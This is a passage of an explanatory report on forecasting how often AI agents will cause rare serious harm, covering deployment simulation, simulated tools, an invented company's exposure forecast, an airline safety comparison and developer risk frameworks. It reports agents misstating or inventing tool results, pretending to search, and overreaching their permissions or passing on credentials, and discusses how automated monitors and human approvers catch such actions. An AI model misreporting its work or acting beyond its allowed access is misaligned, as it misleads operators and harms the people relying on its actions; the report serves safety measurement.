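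Their password experiment shows the cause. A model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set had none, its ten highest scores came only from ordinary attempts, so the line fitted to them did not reflect the optimised attacks.

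Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a small agent that had to cross a grid without stepping on traps. Only about 0.15% of the layouts contained traps, so on average a test of 96 layouts included 0.15 layouts with traps and a deployment of 1,920 included about three. They propose training the model until its failures follow the line. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14 for the agent and about 60 for the password model. But the training needs a sample of the dangerous situations, so it can't prepare a model for a kind of situation nobody has thought of.

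They prove more generally that test and deployment tasks can be almost identical by standard statistical measures, yet the riskiest tasks in each can differ in risk by an arbitrarily large amount once the deployment is large enough. An operator who checks that this year's tasks look similar on average to last year's has therefore learned little about the riskiest ones.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) breaks a rare event into a chain of likelier steps and estimates the probability of each from a small sample. For example, an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can be split into four successive steps of 1 in 10. The method took as few as 200 evaluations. The paper is explicit that the estimates depend on the queries, and they varied substantially with the artificial source of prompts. Eshra and colleagues present them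 as a common measure for comparing models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Replaying past conversations with a new model

Chatbot developers can take realistic queries from their users' past conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe OpenAI's method for doing this, Deployment Simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They sample recent conversations at random, delete the old model's last reply and have the unreleased model write a new one. A grading model then labels each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast of how often that misbehaviour will occur after release. The researchers later check the forecast by applying the same grading model to real traffic.

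OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out conversations with file attachments and all traffic from companies' ChatGPT accounts, the API and Codex, which probably removed most of agents' work. The paper reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or about 7 in 100,000. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

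In 13 cases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. Three of the usual tests' six misses involved extremist content, where they found no failures in either model and so predicted no change. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual tests in 16.

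The GPT-5.4 forecasts are the strictest test because the researchers fixed them before looking at the outcomes. However, they revised the forecasts after the model's release because they had improved the simulation. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies for the two behaviours where the simulation most outperformed a forecast of no change and the two where it did worst relative to that forecast.

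| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

Across all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor. Its predictions were closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much.

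The last row is a 21-fold underestimate. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was a different process for generating replies, which they have since changed.

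OpenAI says Deployment Simulation can't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies has a 37% chance of containing no examples of the behaviour. The invented company in the first example expected one serious incident in 50,000 runs. With about four prompts to a run, as in Claude Code, that is one in 200,000 replies, right at the limit. The company would need five months of its own traffic to collect 200,000 replies.

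Finding an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour takes more data than measuring a known one. With about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, Williams and colleagues could claim to detect new kinds only at rates above about 1 in 35,000. That claim assumes their audit finds any behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

### Agents with simulated tools

Unlike a replayed chat, a replayed agent task needs tools that respond to the model's commands. Letting an unreleased model repeat last month's commands on live systems could cause the harm being forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools by reading each command and writing what the real tool would probably have returned.

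When the second model had to invent tool results, a third model shown a real continuation of a run and a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the second model the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

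The researchers used the method on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI staff using Codex. When they replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were similar to the real ones. Replaying them with GPT-5.5 before its release gave higher rates in most categories. The runs came only from cases where the researchers had the full state of the code. The third model, like the simulator, was based on GPT-5.4, so it may have shared some of the simulator's blind spots.

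The simulator is most reliable when the new model does what the old one did, because it can copy the old results. Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less once the new model takes a different path. For example, if the agent tries a password its predecessor ignored, the simulator has to predict whether the login works. In the competing-hazards model, the simulation can therefore estimate a, the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, much better than b, the chance that the attempt takes effect.

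### Public conversations in place of private ones

Only OpenAI can replay its own traffic, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. Sheahan and Carroll took a random 100,000 of these conversations and had recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each.

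The forecasts were typically within about threefold of the real rates, and 95% were within about elevenfold. They were surprisingly accurate given that the conversations were two to three years old and two thirds had at most two messages from the user. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, the average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with OpenAI's recent data. Tests with WildChat also showed GPT-5.1 using the browser as a calculator at close to the real rate, although no earlier model had done this.

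The substitute is much weaker for agents. Sheahan and Carroll singled out six behaviours connected to agent work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task, and the errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the others. The real rates used for comparison came from ChatGPT, where agents do less than in Codex, so the gap could be wider for coding agents. An outside auditor would need a public collection of agent runs, including the files and tool results, and companies have good reasons not to publish those.

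### Opportunities that no old log contains

In the basic identity, tail extrapolation raises the number of runs and Deployment Simulation updates the propensity. Both methods keep the number of opportunities per run the same as when the company collected its data.

If the online shop replays a year of its agent's report-writing with a newer model, using logs from before the live password was in the folder, the replay cannot include any deletion of live orders. Once the password is there, the true rate is no longer zero, but multiplying the replay's rate of zero by any number of future reports still gives zero. Extrapolating from a line fitted to the replay's scores doesn't help either, because every score comes from a run without the password.

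A less extreme version of the problem arises when the new kind of task already exists but is rare. The overall rate is an average weighted by the mix of tasks:

overall rate = sum over kinds of task of (share of runs × rate for that kind).

Suppose 98% of runs only prepare reports and end in harm once in 100,000, while 2% change live systems and end in harm 100 times in 100,000. The overall rate is about 3 in 100,000. If the share of live-system runs grows to 10%, the overall rate rises to 10.9 in 100,000, 3.7 times as high, even though the rate for each kind of run stays the same. A forecaster can recompute the overall rate for any mix only if the two kinds have been measured separately. The forecaster can't do this for a mix that includes a new kind of task, because its rate hasn't been measured.

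OpenAI's data offer some evidence that a gradual change in the mix of conversations adds only limited error to predictions. Assuming the simulation is otherwise perfect, the worst error from using GPT-5.2's conversations to predict GPT-5.4's behaviour was 2.5-fold. But the two models' conversations were only a few months apart and came from the same chat product. Williams and colleagues also found that the rate of a behaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than it did between that model and the next, though system prompt updates may explain part of the weekly variation.

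They warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", or sudden changes in what a model can do. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and expect that users may put more capable models to new uses. Agents are changing in these ways. Action tools now make up most downloads of agent tools, and automatic approval is the default for many Claude Code users.

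### Replaying old tasks with wider access

One partial remedy is for an operator to rerun the agent on its old tasks in a simulated copy of the original environment, with the new credential or tool added. This would extend the matched controls of the Replit replication to access that a company has not granted yet.

Such a replay would measure the number of opportunities much more precisely than the propensity. Suppose the invented company replays 2,000 old runs with the wider access it plans and finds 120 opportunities. That is 6 per 100 runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 7, which is precise enough for planning. But if the propensity is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of harmful actions is 0.12, so the replay would probably show none. The company could sample many continuations from each opportunity to estimate its elicitation probability, then fit the line to the ten highest probabilities.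 None of these papers has tested that combination on agents.

*PRISM* (2026) shows the practical difficulties of removing an agent's access. It changes which tools an agent has in simulated environments to find out which privileges the agent's tasks need. The paper reports that its judgments may be too optimistic because the simulated tools return a narrower range of results than real ones, and that it assumes a stable mix of tasks. Its estimates of how far damage could spread were usually too high, but it missed cases where the agent passed on a credential reworded in ordinary language. It covers only single agents, so it would not find permissions that agents combine with each other.

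The operator also needs a way to score the replays, since an agent can finish its task and still overreach. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes listing in advance which records and fields the agent may change and whether it may notify anyone. Any other change counts as overreach, even if the request was harmless and the agent was trying to help. Old tasks have no such list because the agent could only read, so somebody would have to write one for each kind of task.

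Another weakness of old tasks is that people usually give an agent more access so that it can do different work. A shop that connects its agent to the live database may want it to process refunds, which is unlike writing a weekly report. Researchers can invent the missing tasks. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) has agents do long office jobs on artificial computers with simulated colleagues, and examines the whole run because many failures don't show in the finished files. The study is about productivity, but the same set-up could include a working password.

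The main advantage of replayed tasks is that models can't easily tell them from real use, and invented tasks lack it. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations were real or tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, along with 5.1% of replayed ones and at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations. The designer of invented tasks also chooses how common each kind is, so the results can provide a rate for each kind but not the mix of tasks in real use.

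Jones and colleagues suggest using a limited beta test to collect queries like those expected later. An operator could do the same with permissions by first giving live credentials to 2% of its agents. The logs would then show both the new opportunities and the new tasks. Going from 2% to all agents is a 50-fold extrapolation, within the range where the line was usually accurate to a factor of ten. The forecast may be too low, because a careful operator would start with its safest work.

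## A twelve-month forecast worked through for one deployment

An operator that cannot yet run such a trial can still forecast exposure by multiplying figures it knows or assumes about its agents' work.

Suppose a software company has some agents that write code and others that deploy releases, change servers and email customers. This is a different invented company from the one in the earlier examples, and it counts opportunities by a different rule:

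opportunities = runs × tool calls per run × share of calls that are irreversible × share that run without approval.

| Input | Starting value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per month | 10,000 | Invented |
| Tool calls per run | 100 | Invented, and 2.5 times the actions in an average Claude Code session |
| Share of calls that are irreversible | 0.8% | Anthropic's sample of API calls, assumed to fit this company |
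| Share that run without approval | 27% | The calls in the same sample with no sign of a person involved |
| Propensity | 1 in 100,000 | Invented |

The company's agents make a million calls a month, of which 8,000 are irreversible. If 27% of those run without approval, the company has 2,160 opportunities a month. It should expect about 0.02 incidents a month, or one every four years.

Anthropic measured the 0.8% and the 27% separately, so multiplying them assumes that the two are unrelated. From these shares alone, the number of opportunities could be anywhere from zero, if people are involved in every irreversible call, to 8,000, if they are involved in none. The 27% is also a minimum, because Claude overcounted human involvement and because a person who was involved may not have approved the call.

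### A year later

Suppose that over twelve months the number of runs, their average length and the irreversible share all double, and the share without approval rises from 27% to 40%. The table adds a low and a high scenario. All the inputs for next year are assumptions.

| | Now | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs per month | 10,000 | 12,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Tool calls per run | 100 | 125 | 200 | 300 |
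| Irreversible share | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Share without approval | 27% | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| **Opportunities per month** | 2,160 | 3,600 | 25,600 | 216,000 |
| Growth | | 1.7-fold | 12-fold | 100-fold |
| Expected incidents per month | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 2.2 |
| Chance of at least one in a month | 2% | 4% | 23% | 88% |

In the central scenario, opportunities for serious harm grow about twelvefold, even though no factor more than doubles. To keep expected incidents at today's level, the company would need agents that do harm about once in 1.2 million opportunities.

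In the low scenario, the company keeps its agents on the same work. In the high scenario, agents take over much more of its operations and most irreversible calls run without approval. The central scenario may be too steep in its third row, where the irreversible share doubles. A further shift towards action tools supports at most a 1.5-fold increase, so a doubling also requires the agents to move into riskier work. With a 1.5-fold increase, the company would have 19,200 opportunities, about nine times today's number.

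An irreversible action can be low-stakes. If only one irreversible call in 20 could do serious harm, the company would have 108 real opportunities a month, and a propensity of 1 in 5,000 would produce the same 0.02 incidents. The forecast growth stays twelvefold as long as that share is constant. If agents began handling payments and the share rose to one in ten, growth would be 24-fold.

The table describes a single month a year from now, but a company setting a budget or buying insurance needs the total for the year. If opportunities grow by the same percentage every month (about 23%), they total 126,000 over the twelve months, which gives 1.3 expected incidents and a 72% chance of at least one. If they grow by the same number every month, they total 178,000, which gives 1.8 expected incidents. Assuming that today's rate continues would give only 0.26 expected incidents for the whole year,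 the same as the central scenario gives for its last month alone.

### How fast use is growing

The doubling of runs is the easiest assumption to compare with outside data, although most of the data measure something other than runs.

Survey data show moderate growth in the use of AI agents at large companies and almost none at smaller ones. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey carried out in May and June. At companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at about 22%. The share of organisations scaling AI of any kind rose from 38% to 44%.

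These figures count companies, so they are of little use for forecasting growth at a company that already starts 10,000 runs a month. Its growth will come from employees using agents more, which adoption surveys don't measure. A forecast of incidents across a whole economy would need both the number of companies using agents and the average number of runs at each, because multiplying them gives total runs.

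Usage data are closer to what the company needs. Anthropic reports that, by the time of its study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and Claude Code users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. That is already half of a normal working week, so further growth will have to come mainly from new users, agents that run in parallel and agents that run unattended.

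*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Employees in non-technical jobs went from two coding-agent sessions a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. A session is roughly a run, so the forecast's first factor rose about 45-fold for these employees in nine months.

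Agent hours are a rougher measure. Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales* explains that the study assumes a 40-hour week for each employee and adds up the running time of every agent and subagent, excluding waits of more than 30 minutes. An hour an agent spends running tests therefore counts as much as an hour spent changing servers.

Spending grew even faster. Anthropic told US regulators that the value of its internal Claude use, at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. On average, it doubled about once a month. But the value also rises when staff switch to a more expensive model or give an agent more text to read, even if the number of runs stays the same.

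Anthropic has also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and that an automated check screened more than a billion of their decisions that month, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If the decisions were spread evenly, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. The invented company's million calls are a thousandth of that volume. One month's figures give no growth rate, so a forecaster can use them only to see how large a deployment can become.

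Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory which builds its own models does not represent most companies. Its staff also have unusually good access to those models. Most other companies pay for each model call, and about 20% of the respondents in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said operating costs had constrained their use of AI.

A doubling in a year is well above the growth in company surveys and far below the growth inside Anthropic. The high scenario's fivefold rise would suit a company whose non-technical staff are just starting to use agents. The low scenario's 20% rise would suit a company that has reached its budget limit.

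There is less evidence for longer runs. In a survey by Anthropic, which sells these agents, 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work and 81% planned more complex uses in 2026. We can't infer from these plans how many calls an agent will make. The median turn length in Claude Code has also stayed steady, which is a reason to take the low scenario's 125 calls seriously.

The evidence for the approval share is stronger, at least for expert users. From August to December 2025, the average number of interventions by Anthropic's staff per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

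### Which assumption matters most

The forecast is a product, so a 10% error in any factor causes a 10% error in the total, but some factors are more uncertain than others. In the next table, each factor goes from its low value to its high value while the others stay at their central values.

| Factor changed | Opportunities at low value | Opportunities at high value | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
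| Runs | 15,400 | 64,000 | 4.2 |
| Irreversible share | 12,800 | 38,400 | 3.0 |
| Calls per run | 16,000 | 38,400 | 2.4 |
| Share without approval | 19,200 | 38,400 | 2.0 |

The number of runs matters most here, because its assumed range is the widest. It is also easy to estimate, since the company probably already has a budget for its agents. The irreversible share matters second most, and the company can measure it only by inspecting its tools and logs.

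The low and high scenarios differ 60-fold because each puts all four factors at the same end of their ranges. That is unlikely if the factors vary independently. Suppose each range has an 80% chance of containing the true value, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The width R of the combined 80% range is then given by

(ln R)² = (ln 4.2)² + (ln 3.0)² + (ln 2.4)² + (ln 2.0)².

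R comes to about 8, and the combined range runs from roughly 10,000 to 80,000 opportunities a month. Even the bottom of that range is over four times today's figure. But the factors may move together, because a company that is enthusiastic about agents will probably start more runs, give them longer tasks and drop approvals. The more closely the factors move together, the closer the range comes to the full 3,600 to 216,000.

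Propensity is much more uncertain than any of the four factors, because the company has no measurement to support its figure of 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 10,000, the central scenario gives 2.6 incidents a month, and at 1 in a million it gives one about every three years. An error in propensity changes today's figure and the forecast by the same factor, so the forecast of twelvefold growth is much more certain than the forecast of 0.26 incidents a month. Growth would be faster if propensity also rose. The 1.6-fold rise calculated earlier for agents that lose their rules on longer runs would bring the total to 0.41 incidents a month.

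The forecast also assumes that approved calls are perfectly safe. If approvers refuse only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's paid testers did, most approved calls are opportunities too. Expected incidents would then be 0.07 a month now and 0.59 in the central scenario. Both figures are higher than in the main forecast, but growth falls from twelvefold to eightfold, because removing the approval step makes a call only slightly riskier.

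### Factors that overlap

Longer runs may add mostly harmless edits. An average run has 0.8 irreversible calls today and 3.2 in the central scenario, which assumes that the second hundred calls in a run are as risky as the first. If the second hundred were mainly file edits and tests, and only 0.1% of them were irreversible, a run would have 1.7 irreversible calls. The company would then have 13,600 opportunities a month, 6.3 times today's figure. If the irreversible share of the first hundred calls also stayed at today's 0.8%, the monthly total would be only 3.3 times today's.

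The 0.8% figure has a similar problem. Anthropic cautions that sampling individual calls overrepresents agents that make many calls in a row, such as repeated file edits. An agent that reads a complaint and sends a reply may make only five calls, one of them irreversible.

The company can avoid this by forecasting each kind of agent separately. Suppose 9,000 of its present runs are coding runs, in which 0.4% of calls are irreversible, and 1,000 are operations runs, in which 4.4% are. Together they make the same 8,000 irreversible calls, but the operations runs account for 55% of them. If runs stay the same length and all the growth to 20,000 runs comes from coding, irreversible calls would rise to 12,000, or 0.6% of all calls. If all the growth comes from operations, they would rise to 52,000, or 2.6%. A change in the mix of work could therefore produce the high scenario's 2.4% by itself.

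Some limits apply to several factors at once. For example, the same budget limits both the number of runs and the calls per run. If the company could afford only twice as many calls in total, instead of four times, the central scenario would fall to 12,800 opportunities.

The amount of business a company does also limits some kinds of irreversible action. At Anthropic, code commits (saved sets of changes) per engineer rose 5.1-fold between December 2025 and May 2026, but invoices processed per accounts employee rose only 1.4-fold, according to Financial Express. Unlike code, which a company can always write more of, payments are limited by the invoices it receives, so once agents handle all of them, the number of payments should grow about as fast as the business.

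Other overlaps increase the total. Diario TI reports that agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions at Anthropic waiting for new instructions. An agent that never had to wait could do up to five times as much in the same period. If the company drops approvals, it may therefore get more calls as well as a larger share of calls without approval, and a forecaster who changed only the share would underestimate the growth.

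### Restricting access and approvals

The company directly controls some of these factors. The table shows the central scenario with three measures applied one at a time, assuming that the irreversible share doubles for both coding and operations agents.

| Measure | Expected incidents per month |
|---|---|
| None | 0.26 |
| Keep the share without approval at 27% | 0.17 |
| Remove irreversible tools from coding agents | 0.14 |
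| Add an automated check that blocks 89% of harmful actions | 0.03 |

The 89% is auto mode's result in Anthropic's experiment. If the check performed worse on the deploying company's own systems, more incidents would remain. Taking tools away from coding agents doesn't depend on detection. It cuts the total by nearly half, even though coding agents account for 90% of runs, because the operations agents keep their access.

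Tests of human approval make it very doubtful that having people approve every irreversible call would prevent all incidents, although the formula implies it would. If approvers caught 13.6% of harmful actions, universal approval would reduce expected incidents from 0.59 to 0.55. If they caught half, it would reduce them from 0.45 to 0.32.

Reviewing all 64,000 irreversible calls a month in the central scenario would also take about 356 hours at an assumed 20 seconds each, which is more than two people's full-time work. Approvers working at that pace would probably catch less. Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck at Anthropic, where even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents write. If only one irreversible call in 20 could do serious harm, the company could ask for approval of just those 3,200, which would take about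 18 hours a month.

Automated screening can cover every call, and its records would help the company check its assumptions. Anthropic's check blocked about one decision in 47,000 in August. At that rate the invented company would see about 21 blocked calls a month now and 85 in the central scenario. OpenAI's reviewing agent refused seven actions in 10,000, about 33 times as often, so the number of blocks depends heavily on the check's rules. Anthropic's later review of its logs flags one to two cases per 1,000, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That review may use a broader definition or a different unit, so the gap between Anthropic's two rates does not show how many harmful actions the first check missed.

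The company can test the forecast by counting opportunities in its logs. Incidents are too rare to use for this, since there is a 91% chance that the first three months pass without one even if the central scenario is right. With steady percentage growth, there should be about 4,000 opportunities in the third month. If the logs show 8,000, opportunities are growing faster than the high scenario assumes, and the company has nine months left to restrict access.

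## Risk targets under growing exposure: airlines and AI developers

Suppose the invented company promises that its agents will cause no more incidents next year than this year. If opportunities for harm grow twelvefold, it can keep that promise only by making harm much less likely at each one or by allowing fewer of them. The airline industry faced the same problem in the 1990s, although its traffic was growing far more slowly.

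### A crash almost every week

After a TWA airliner exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing all 230 people on board, President Clinton set up the White House Commission on Aviation Safety and Security under Vice President Al Gore. Its *Final Report* (1997) put the fatal accident rate of US commercial aviation at 0.3 per million departures. The rate had fallen steeply between 1950 and 1970 but had stayed flat for the two decades since. Traffic was still growing, and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, expected more than 800 million passengers in 2007, up from just over half a billion. If the rate stayed flat, the number of accidents would grow with traffic. Boeing projected that unless the worldwide rate fell, an airliner would crash somewhere almost every week by 2015.

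Public figures give a similar result. *Worldwide Airline Fatalities*, a US Census Bureau table, lists 24 fatal accidents on scheduled flights in 1996. World airline departures rose from 19.0 million that year to 33.4 million in 2015, according to IndexMundi's *World*, a copy of international statistics. At the 1996 accident rate, 2015 traffic would produce about 42 fatal accidents a year (24 × 1.76), or one every nine days. The average rate for 1992 to 1996 gives 54 a year, or about one a week. The two series may not cover exactly the same airlines, but the projection needed only a constant accident rate and a traffic forecast.

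The commission recommended cutting the US fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. It considered the transport secretary's earlier goal of zero accidents unrealistic, according to a press account (Arkansas Online, 2007). The case for action had been based on a forecast of the number of crashes, but the target was a rate. If flights grew in line with passengers, 1.6 times as many passengers and a rate one-fifth as high would reduce the number of accidents to about a third.

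### What happened to traffic and accidents

Government and industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to meet the goal. According to an FAA analyst's article in AeroSafety World (2007), its teams studied detailed accident reports, listed the problems in each chain of events and scored possible remedies, then kept those that airlines and manufacturers could afford and carry out. Whether the industry met the 80% goal depends on the measure.

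| Measure for US commercial aviation | Period | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident rate | 1997 to 2007 | about 65% |
| Risk removed by the team's projects (estimate) | to September 2007 | 73% |
| Fatality risk | 1998 to 2008 | 83% |

Only the top row uses the commission's measure, averaged over three years because crashes are sporadic. Even that figure is rough. Arkansas Online gives rounded rates of one fatal accident in nearly 2 million departures, falling to one in 4.5 million, which is a drop of slightly under 60%. The 73% comes from estimating how far each project would have reduced the risk of past accidents. The 83% is from FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*. An AI developer that promised a fivefold improvement would probably get similarly varied results from its own measures, so it would have to choose one in advance.

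Flightglobal's *Airline Safety & Losses* (2016) gives the following worldwide averages of traffic, rate and count for Western-built jets, which carry over 90% of the world's traffic. The last row is the product of the other two.

| | 1990s | 2010 to 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flights per fatal accident | 1.49 million | 7.5 million | rate fell 5.0-fold |
| Fatal accidents a year | 10.5 | 3.8 | fell 2.8-fold |
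| Flights a year | 15.6 million | 28.5 million | rose 1.8-fold |

The rate fell fivefold, but the count fell only 2.8-fold because air traffic grew. The improvement took closer to two decades than one.

In 2015, the year for which Boeing's projection showed weekly crashes, Flightglobal counted no fatal accidents among Western-built jets and eight among small carriers' turboprops. These figures exclude two jets that investigators believe were destroyed deliberately, killing 374 people (Marshall, 2016, *2015 Year in Review*). Including them brings the total to ten fatal events, far fewer than one a week.

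The projection described what would happen if the rate stayed flat, so the fall in the rate did not prove it wrong. It is hard to say how much of the fall the US target caused, because engines became more reliable and new cockpit systems warned pilots of mountains ahead. According to Arkansas Online, some of the improvement may also be luck.

Fatal commercial jet accidents fell while traffic grew. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares 2016–2025 with the decade before. Departures rose 22% and the fatal accident rate fell 60%, which implies that the number of fatal accidents fell to about 49% of its earlier level (1.22 × 0.40). The actual number fell from 65 to 31, or to 48%.

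Part of the airlines' method would suit agents. As crashes became rarer, airlines began to search the records of safe flights for warning signs. US Airways found that many of its planes were approaching Charlotte too fast and too steeply, although none had crashed there as a result, and the FAA changed the approach procedure. An operator of agents can likewise treat blocked commands and refused logins as warning signs. These events happen often enough to count every month.

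### How far propensity has to fall

The rule behind the airline target follows from the basic identity. If exposure grows by a factor G and the expected number must stay the same, then

required propensity = present propensity / G.

If opportunities grow by a factor of G, propensity has to fall by a fraction 1 − 1/G to keep the number of incidents constant. If opportunities double, propensity has to fall by 50%. To halve the number of incidents, the company would have to divide propensity by 2G.

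In the central scenario of the twelve-month forecast, the invented company's agents go from 2,160 to 25,600 opportunities for serious harm a month. To keep monthly incidents at their current level, the agents would have to go from one harmful action in 100,000 opportunities to about one in 1.2 million, a 92% fall in one year. The airlines aimed for an 80% fall in ten years, or 15% a year, while world departures grew by about 3% a year. If the company achieved an 80% fall within twelve months, it would still end the year with about 2.4 times as many incidents a month as it has now.

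Incidents also accumulate while the company waits for a safer model. At today's rate, it would expect 0.26 incidents over the year. Suppose opportunities grow by the same percentage every month, and propensity stays at 1 in 100,000 for six months before a new model lowers it to 1 in 1.2 million. The company would then expect 0.28 incidents in the first half of the year and 0.37 by the end. That total is about 40% above its yearly target, even though the new model reached the required propensity six months early.

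### The trials needed to verify it

A company that needs a propensity of 1 in 1.2 million also has to find out whether its agents have reached it. Suppose an agent goes through n independent opportunities in a test and does no harm. If its true propensity is p, the chance of that result is about e<sup>−np</sup>, by the same approximation as in the Poisson step. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since e<sup>−3</sup> is almost exactly 0.05,

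95% upper bound ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, and it implies that verifying a propensity of p takes 3/p opportunities without a failure. The table applies the rule to the forecast's three scenarios.

| Scenario | Growth in opportunities | Required propensity | Failure-free trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Low | 1.7-fold | 1 in 170,000 | 500,000 |
| Central | 12-fold | 1 in 1.2 million | 3.6 million |
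| High | 100-fold | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

Each trial is one opportunity, and a run in the central scenario contains 1.28 opportunities on average, so 3.6 million trials would take about 2.8 million ordinary runs. Tests that present the agent with an opportunity directly need fewer runs, but the agent may be more likely to take the opportunity in these tests than in ordinary work.

An agent that only just meets the requirement, with a true propensity of 1 in 1.2 million, has a 5% chance of passing this test by getting through 3.6 million trials without harm. To have an even chance of passing, an agent would need a propensity of about 1 in 5 million. The company could instead allow one harmful trial. This raises the number of trials to about 5.7 million, but makes a good agent less likely to fail because of one unlucky trial.

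Independent trials require varied situations. In the ROGUE-AI replications, differences between the rebuilt incidents explained most of the variation in harm, so running the same hundred situations 36,000 times each would provide a lot of information about those situations but little about others. Extrapolating from the riskiest cases can reduce the number of trials needed, but the errors were often as large as a factor of ten.

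The company can't rely on watching its own live agents instead, because the check would take nearly 12 years and no company will run the same model that long. At 2,160 opportunities a month, 300,000 of them take nearly 12 years, and at 25,600 a month, 3.6 million take about the same time. Growth in use doesn't shorten the wait under a count target, because the expected number of incidents per month stays the same and the number of months needed without an incident is always three divided by that number.

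Splitting the requirement between the agent and an automated check is more practical. If the check blocks 89% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's did in its experiment, only 11% get through, so the agent's propensity can be as high as about 1 in 130,000. Verifying that takes about 390,000 trials instead of 3.6 million. The company can test the check separately by planting harmful commands, which needs at most a few thousand trials. The two results can be multiplied only if the check catches the agent's own harmful actions as reliably as planted ones, which it won't if it misses the kinds the agent is most likely to take.

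### What AI developers and regulators have set

Unlike the airline target, the best-known public commitments on AI risk set neither a rate of incidents nor a yearly count. They differ in whether growth in use would lead to a new review.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The invented company's agents could delete a customer database every month without causing harm near that scale. When a model reaches a stated level of capability in areas such as hacking or biology, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't give a probability that would count as sufficient.

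The framework requires a new review when deployment conditions change so much that the earlier assessment no longer applies, and it gives significant new features as an example. Connecting a model to many more live systems might meet that test, but a twelvefold rise in opportunities for serious harm might not if it came from more runs, longer runs and fewer approvals, since each of those changes is gradual.

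Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to what a model can do. Its 2025 versions required a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power (a measure that includes better training methods) or after six months of accumulated improvements from further training and similar techniques. Neither trigger depends on how many agents customers run. Anthropic's risk reports come closer to describing total risk. Its 2025 pilot report on sabotage by its own models judged the risk that they would contribute to a catastrophe to be very low but not completely negligible. That wording doesn't show whether ten times as many agents would change the judgment.

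The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is voluntary. For each systemic risk, including loss of control over a model, a company that signs the code defines its own risk tiers and explains why it accepts the remaining risk. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also use propensities or risk estimates. The code therefore allows a developer to adopt a rate or a count as its limit but requires neither.

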